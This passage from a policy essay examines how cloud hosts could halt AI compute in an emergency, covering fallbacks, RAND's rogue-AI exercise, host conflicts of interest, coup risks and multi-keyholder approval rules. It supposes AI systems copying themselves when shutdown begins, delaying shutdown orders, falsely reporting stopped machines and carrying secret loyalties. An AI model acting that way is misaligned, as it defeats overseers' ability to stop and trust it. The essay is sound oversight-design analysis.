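A halt by the hosts would be much less destructive than a pulse or an internet shutdown. It wouldn't damage the chips, and the hosts could reverse it. But it would miss any copies on personal computers, the situation Vermeer's options are meant for, so the two kinds of measure suit different stages of an emergency. If officials used both, the hosts should act first, because an internet shutdown could interrupt the connections the hosts use to manage their machines.

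The damage would depend on how precisely the hosts could shut down AI. If a host disconnected a whole building that ran both AI and ordinary services, the hospital group could lose its patient records as well as its AI. The records would stay online if the host stopped only the AI chips.

If AI systems were shut down, some ordinary services that use them in the background would fail too. A hospital's login system might use a model to check each login attempt for fraud, and refuse everyone if the model doesn't respond. Doctors would then be locked out of records even though the server storing them still worked.

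RAND has run exercises in which participants act out AI emergencies. Jackson reports that working out what to shut down could be impossible in the time available unless emergency services and local AI firms had prepared. He adds that firefighters may have clear authority to cut power to a burning building, but that cutting off a data centre because of a suspect AI agent would be legally much more complicated.

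### Stopping by priority

A halt would do less harm if the most important services could continue. A government could rank the uses of AI in advance, with hospital pharmacies and water treatment at the top, payments and food deliveries next, and advertising and training new models at the bottom. Cloud hosts would stop the bottom group first, and the top group only if the danger required it.

The essential services may not need much compute. If they used 10% of the world's AI compute, the 29% outside the five largest hosts would be almost three times what they needed. But the highest bidders would probably take that capacity, so the government would have to reserve some of it for hospitals and make sure they had copies of their systems there.

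Every company would have a reason to call itself essential, and a host usually can't see what a tenant's model is doing. A dangerous system might run under a hospital's account. Limiting what each exempt customer can use would reduce this risk. The pharmacy might keep 16 chips and a connection only to its own wards and its wholesaler, which would be enough to check prescriptions but of little use for running a thousand automated companies. Jackson recommends similar limits in normal times, such as a maximum number of orders that an AI agent can place in an hour.

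Stopping in stages also gives a hostile system time to react. If officials thought an AI might copy itself elsewhere as soon as the first machines went down, they might have to stop everything at once and restore service to the hospitals afterwards. The pharmacy would need a way to cope for those first hours.

### Simple fallbacks

A fallback can be much cruder than the system it replaces. The hospital group could let patients turn up and queue, and reorder the same drugs as last month. Insurers could pay it last month's average and correct the amount later. These substitutes would waste time and money, but they would prevent the empty clinics and the cash crisis. Prescription checks are harder to replace, so the group might train nurses to help or keep an older program that compares each prescription with a fixed list of dangerous combinations.

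AWS's *Implement break-glass operational runbooks* advises cloud customers on such fallbacks. A runbook is a set of step-by-step instructions, and "break-glass" refers to the glass over a fire alarm. The document recommends that a company list all critical processes that depend on AI agents, rank them by the harm their loss would cause, and write runbooks for the worst cases first. Each runbook should explain how to do the work by hand, whom to call and when to return to automation.

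The guidance also recommends fixed triggers, so that staff don't lose time debating whether to switch. Examples are an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes and the complete loss of the agents for five minutes. Staff should keep offline copies of the runbook, since it is useless if stored only on the system that has failed, and more than one or two people should know how to follow it.

This advice is meant for a "brief manual period", and a month of manual work is harder. Three pharmacists might manage one night shift by hand, but not thirty shifts in a row. A plan for a long halt would also need a list of retired staff, larger stocks of drugs, and an agreement with the bank about credit.

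Companies may not want to pay for any of this. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep people closely involved to lose to competitors that don't. But Jackson argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage, because long-run success depends on the benefit of AI minus the cost of its accidents. In his illustration, a country that gets advanced AI later but has 5% lower accident costs eventually overtakes the leader.

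How long the second country takes to overtake the leader depends on how much accidents cost. Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year before accidents, which cost the leader $95 billion a year and the second country 5% less. The leader then gains $5 billion a year and the second country $9.75 billion. If the second country starts three years later, its total gains pass the leader's a little over six years after the leader started. If accidents cost the leader only $10 billion a year, catching up with the same 5% advantage would take more than 500 years. Firms that have had few accidents therefore have little reason to prepare unless an insurer or a regulator gives them one.

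How much a firm gains from preparing also depends on whether others prepare. The hospital group gains little from a manual ordering procedure if its wholesaler can't take orders by phone. Jackson points to a similar problem after the attacks of September 2001, when scholars worried that companies would not invest in protection if their neighbours' weaknesses could still cause them to fail. One remedy they suggested was for businesses to prepare together.

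### Separating AI from ordinary services

Hosts could put AI chips in separate halls with their own power and network switches, so that stopping the AI would leave patient records and payroll systems running. The largest AI sites, such as Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, already come close to this. Elsewhere, Jackson wants data centres to invest in ways to identify and stop a single tenant's system. Separate halls would cost more to build, and data would take slightly longer to travel between a company's database and its AI.

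The software needs a similar division. Programmers could design the hospital's login system to admit doctors with a password and a code whenever the fraud model doesn't respond. They would have to make that choice for each connection to an AI service, and many companies probably don't have a complete list of those connections.

### Rehearsing a halt

A rehearsal is a practical way to complete the list. AWS recommends that staff talk through their runbooks every three months and carry out the manual procedures in a test environment every six. But a test environment may not include the wholesaler, the port or the customs office, so it can miss dependencies between companies. A whole region would have to switch off its less critical AI to find those, first for an hour and then for a day, with the hospitals' systems on standby.

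In the simple model above, two one-day rehearsals a year would together reduce output by about 0.1 days. If they cut the output lost in a thirty-day halt by 10%, they would save two days of output per halt. On average, the rehearsals would save more output than they lost if the chance of such a halt was more than about 5% a year. The model doesn't count the benefit of rehearsals during accidental outages, which are much more common.

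In an accidental outage, the hospital group would use the same printed lists, drug stocks and trained nurses. Manual procedures work in both cases, though they are usually slower. Separate halls would also limit the spread of some faults. A copy of the AI system at a second large host is among the best protections against an accident, but it would be useless if all the large hosts stopped together. A company that spends its whole resilience budget on a second cloud may have very few outages and still be unable to survive a halt.

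## Who would decide to use the switch, and who could misuse it?

The five largest hosts are all American, so in an emergency the US president would probably decide whether to order them to stop. The president's advisers would first have to work out what was happening, and they might blame the wrong party.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In spring 2025, RAND began running an exercise to see how the president's advisers might respond to an attack by AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs with a total of 50 participants: seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. For two hours, they played members of the Principals Committee, which advises the president on national security, and nobody played a cloud host.

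At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players don't know who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computers worldwide and are taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

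The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly ask for China's help while mobilising against it, so a wrong guess about the attacker might rule out the right response.

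The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Officials could therefore order a small halt before investigators had identified the culprit. A halt across all large hosts would be harder to justify at that stage, because it would hurt the country if the culprit turned out to be China.

In all four runs, the players thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down the affected robots and vehicles. It would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and operated these machines. The players also wanted, but did not have, estimates of the economic and social damage from their own emergency measures.

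The exercise was meant to find gaps in the country's preparations, so it can't predict what a real committee would recommend. But delay in working out what is happening is a common problem. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that players who had no agreed definition of a national crisis spent their time debating what they faced instead of responding. AI companies have not settled what counts as an emergency either. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

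Governments could agree on such thresholds in advance. For example, they might agree to isolate the affected data centres whenever one developer's agents were found without permission on the machines of three different hosts. The threshold should be low enough to leave time to act. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A halt is useful only while control can be regained, and an incident might pass that point while officials are still arguing about the evidence.

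### What a host would lose

Hosts could act within minutes, but officials may not be able to rely on them to act first. AI developers are among the hosts' largest customers, and several hosts own part of the developers they serve.

Microsoft is the clearest case, with a stake of about 27% in OpenAI that was worth about $135 billion when OpenAI announced its new corporate structure in October 2025. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and was owed another $6 billion, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP. OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales, according to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*.

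Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. The Decoder's *Amazon pours $33B into Anthropic* reports that Amazon added $5 billion in April 2026 to the $8 billion it had already invested, and may add $20 billion more if Anthropic meets commercial targets. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) reports that Google committed another $40 billion that month. Amazon had also invested $50 billion in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*.

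| Host | Developer | Host's investment | Developer's commitment to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% | $250 billion of cloud services |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50 billion | About $100 billion of cloud services |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $13 billion, and up to $33 billion in total | More than $100 billion over ten years |
| Google | Anthropic | An estimated 14%, before the $40 billion commitment | Use of up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity |

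Microsoft could easily afford to lose OpenAI's business for a month. At last year's rate, that would be about $2 billion, or 0.6% of Microsoft's reported annual revenue of $331 billion. But if the halt reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft's stake would lose $13.5 billion, almost seven times as much. A government could compensate a host for a month's lost sales, but it could hardly promise to cover a fall in the value of the host's investments.

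Google has a similar problem. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of $62.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Almost half came from revaluing its stakes in private companies, mainly Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). If Google stopped Anthropic's machines, Alphabet might have to report a large loss.

An investor also has a reason to stop a dangerous system early, since a disaster could make its stake worthless. But it would bear only a small part of the total harm, so it might wait longer than the public would want. A host with its own AI models might instead act too quickly, because a halt could remove a competitor. Microsoft and Amazon hold stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which may make them less likely to favour one over the other but more reluctant to stop both.

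A legal order would take the decision away from the host, but the government would still need the host's information. Players in the RAND exercise recognised that officials would rely on the owners and operators of the affected networks to find out what the AI was doing. A host would therefore supply much of the evidence against a tenant, even one in which it had invested billions.

### Power over the hub

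In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman explain how a government can use private networks to coerce others. They describe a network as a set of nodes, such as banks or computers, joined by ties that carry money or information. New nodes tend to connect to those that already have many ties, because most of the customers are there. So a few nodes become hubs, which the others can avoid only with great difficulty.

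Whoever governs a hub gains two powers. One is the ability to collect information that passes through it, called the panopticon effect after a prison designed so that a few guards could watch every inmate. The other is the ability to deny others access, called the chokepoint effect. Businesses build hubs for efficiency, and governments later find that they can use them for other purposes.

To control a hub on its territory, a government needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner obey. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could use SWIFT, the Belgian organisation that carries payment messages between banks, both to monitor others and to cut them off. On the internet, the United States could make technology companies hand over foreigners' data (the panopticon effect), but in 2019 it lacked the institutions to make them cut other businesses off.

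That limit may no longer protect AI customers. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models applied to a developer rather than a host, but it showed that the government had found a legal way to deny access to AI.

Hosts fit the theory well in other respects, since they know who rents large numbers of chips and can cut off a customer. In *Choke Points*, Farrell and Newman themselves mention cloud data centres in the United States as an example.

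Cloud hosting is easier to leave than SWIFT. A bank needs the same messaging network as the banks it pays, whereas a shipping firm can move its AI to another host and still trade with the same ports. Hosting is concentrated mainly because data centres are expensive and chips are scarce. A country that can afford both can build its own hub without persuading anyone else to join.

### Which government controls the machines?

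The United States and China are in the best position to use these powers. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts 90% of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI in the two countries. Its figure comes from Epoch AI's data on large chip clusters in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States in May 2025. Together, the two figures would leave roughly 15% in China.

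A government can give orders to companies based in its territory, including those that operate data centres abroad. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

Two governments can have power over the same data center if it is in one country and its owner is based in the other. Oracle, for example, operates a cloud for the government of Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the US government ordered Oracle to stop those chips, engineers in the United States might be able to do so remotely. But Abu Dhabi's government could order the local staff to restart them, and its police could enter the building. A US order would therefore be most reliable for machines in the United States.

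### Could a small group use the switch to seize power?

Few people would need to cooperate to halt most of the world's AI, and they could misuse that power if they had the wrong motives. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. They think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try.

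Even dictators today need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. AI systems that could do the same work might be loyal only to an institution's leader. Someone could also give widely used systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which could plan a coup, design weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

Hosting adds a new group of people who could refuse to go along with a coup. If the plotters replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems, those systems would still need data centres, and engineers at the host could turn them off. This check would be strongest against the leaders of a company that rents its machines. It would be weaker against the leaders of Google, Meta or SpaceX, which own theirs, and against a president who could order the hosts to keep the machines running. The engineers might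 also be unable to tell an AI with a secret loyalty from any other workload until the coup was almost over.

A group that controlled the switch could disable everyone else's AI and gain most of the AI compute still running, without building anything. Suppose it ordered a worldwide emergency halt but exempted one host with 16% of the world's AI compute. If Chinese companies owned 5% and ignored the order, the exempt host would have 16/21, or about 76%, of the compute still running.

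The list of exemptions may need more protection than the order to stop. Exempting hospitals saves lives, but a "national security" exemption could cover the machines a group needed to seize power. Capping the number of chips each exempt user can run would help, but someone outside the executive should also approve the list.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their most capable systems with several institutions, audit models for secret loyalties and enforce rules against misuse. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. But if a government bought from both OpenAI and Anthropic, Amazon could be hosting both. To be independent, the suppliers would also need separate hosts, and at least one supplier's AI should be able to run without permission from whoever controls the switch.

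### Capture by attackers or by AI

An outsider might also take control of the switch. A criminal or hostile state would try to set it off to cause damage, while an AI system that people wanted to stop would try to keep it from working. A safeguard against one kind of attack can make the other easier, because each extra check makes a false order less likely to go through but gives an attacker another place to block a real one.

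The danger would grow if hosts let AI systems run more of the hosting operations. Such a system could delay a shutdown order or report that machines had stopped when they were still running. If a host used a tenant's model for this work, the host would depend on that model to shut itself down. RAND's report on emergency preparedness warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

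Hosts could reduce this dependence by keeping staff who can stop the machines by hand, and by practising regularly without help from AI. They also need a way to check that the machines have stopped without relying on their own software. When thousands of chips stop, a data centre's power use falls sharply, so inspectors could compare the host's report with readings from an independent electricity meter. The readings would not show which systems had stopped, but they would reveal a false claim that a whole site was idle.

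### Why using the switch weakens it

Every cut-off also gives other governments and companies a reason to stop relying on the hosts. Farrell and Newman found this pattern in older networks. After the United States barred the Chinese company ZTE from its supply chains, China's government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. When Western politicians threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT, Russia looked for other ways to make payments. President Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

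Farrell and Newman think the greatest risk to American power comes from America's allies, who depend more on these networks and have the means to build alternatives. Rivals have also learned to use the method. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* argues that the United States now faces other powers with chokepoints of their own.

Many governments are already building alternatives to foreign AI. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) counts what it calls sovereign AI projects, in which a government invests public money in domestic computers, models or data for strategic reasons. It found one such project in January 2023 and 184 across 67 countries by the middle of 2026. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026, including 13 in Europe, and four-fifths of the new projects were for infrastructure such as data centres.

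Spain and the European Union are planning a $97 million project in Galicia to provide a supercomputer and support services for AI in health care. The German state of Bavaria also started a project in the first half of 2026. South Korea partly funded a 519-billion-parameter model that a group led by SK Telecom trained from scratch on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. About 40% of the model projects CNAS tracks now start from scratch, and CNAS says more countries are doing this because they fear losing access to foreign suppliers.

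Fear of a cut-off is only one reason for these projects. Governments also want jobs, models that understand their languages, and protection for sensitive data. The number of new projects fell from 51 in the second half of 2025 to 41 in the next six months, and the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic came too late in that period to explain many of the 41. Individual decisions, such as the International Criminal Court's move to German software after its prosecutor lost his email, are clearer evidence of a reaction to the risk of a cut-off.

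So far these projects have done little to weaken the hosts' power. About half openly depend on an American partner, since more than three-fifths name a foreign partner and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that national data centres only move the dependence to another layer, and Brookings (2026) argues that no country can separate itself entirely from AI's global foundations.

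If a country moves its AI from Amazon to its own data centre with Nvidia chips, it still depends on the United States for new chips, but no American host can shut down the chips the country already has.

The projects are also small. Even if each of Abu Dhabi's roughly 4,000 Blackwell chips were as powerful as three H100s, together they would provide less than 0.1% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. The projects' owners would need many more such sites to noticeably reduce the hyperscalers' share.

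That could change if cut-offs became common. Suppose each one led customers to move 5% of the five hosts' remaining compute to other owners. The hosts' share would fall from 71% to just under 50% after seven cut-offs. The 5% is invented, but the example shows why a government might avoid using the switch in trade disputes. Each use for a minor purpose would leave less compute that the government could cut off in an emergency.

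National clouds would also make the switch harder to abuse, because a group that took control of the American hosts could not disable AI in a country with its own machines. But a worldwide halt would then need that country's consent. CNAS advises Washington to make access to American AI more predictable and transparent, which would reduce other countries' fear of a cut-off without the United States giving up the power to impose one through the hosts.

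### How many people should have to agree?

Clear rules about who may order a halt would help make use of the switch more predictable. A simple rule is to give keys to several people or institutions and require a set number of them to approve a halt. The keyholders might include the president, a judge, a regulator, a representative of the cloud hosts and an allied government.

Suppose there are five keyholders, and each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive halt, independently of the others. If *m* approvals are required, the chance that an abusive halt goes through is the chance that at least *m* of the five approve it. In a real emergency, suppose all five consider the request at the same time, and each takes an hour on average to approve it. If approvals arrive at a constant rate, the average wait for *m* of *n* keyholders is

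1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − m + 1) hours.

With five people deciding at once, the first approval takes a fifth of an hour on average. Four people are then left, so the next takes another quarter of an hour, and so on.

| Approvals required, out of five | Chance that an abusive halt goes through | Average wait in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 12 minutes |
| 2 | 8% | 27 minutes |
| 3 | 0.9% | 47 minutes |
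| 4 | 0.05% | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2 hours 17 minutes |

Each additional approval makes abuse much less likely but delays the halt. Requiring all five would also let a single keyholder, perhaps the hosts' representative, block the halt. That representative's company might have billions invested in the developer. Adding spare keyholders has the reverse effect. If three of seven had to approve instead of three of five, the average wait would fall to 31 minutes, but the chance of abuse would rise to 2.6%.

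The keyholders also have to be independent. If there is a 5% chance that one person controls all five, perhaps because that person appointed them, the chance of abuse can't fall below 5% however many approvals the rule requires. A judge and an allied government may therefore be more useful than three more officials from the same administration.

Even 12 minutes may be too long, since someone could copy a large model over a host's connection in under three. One answer is to let a single keyholder order a stop that ends after six hours unless two others approve it. In a real emergency, the other approvals would almost always arrive in time. An abusive order would often go through, but it would end after six hours, long before most firms ran out of stock or cash. Someone could still issue one six-hour order after another, so the rule would also need a limit on repeats.

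### Courts, a separate channel and public logs

A court could rule on a halt before or after it happens. When a tenant has broken a rule but poses no immediate danger, a judge has time to hear both sides first. In an emergency, a judge could review the order within a day or two and release machines that officials had no good reason to stop. The judge would need technical advice from people who work for neither the government nor the host. They may be hard to find because, as players in the RAND exercise noted, most AI experts work for private companies.

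An order also has to reach the data centres. In one run of the RAND exercise, players pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a separate, secure channel. This channel should not depend on the hosts' own clouds or on the software that normally manages customers' machines. It would also be safer if it could only stop machines, not start them or read data. An intruder could then cause an outage but not steal a model or take over the chips.

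Staff at the data centres could receive the order and carry it out. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people, so two posts at each of the 86 large data centres that Epoch AI tracks would take about 860 people and cover 44% of the world's AI compute. In two runs, players who discussed building shutdown switches into many kinds of connected products worried about security and civil rights. A switch limited to large data centres would raise fewer of these concerns than one that reached into people's cars and homes.

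A public log would record who ordered each halt, who approved it, which machines stopped and which were exempt. It would make abuse harder to hide and give courts and journalists a record to check, though it couldn't prevent abuse. Publishing the details at once might warn the target, so officials could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the order immediately and the text a few days later. Anyone could then check the text against the fingerprint to see whether the order had been changed.

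Other governments could read the log too. If it showed that the United States had used the switch only in emergencies, its allies would have less reason to move their AI elsewhere. China might still see a sudden halt as preparation for an attack. Players in all four runs of the RAND exercise wanted a private channel to Beijing for dealing with a rogue AI. Officials would have to set up that channel before they needed it.
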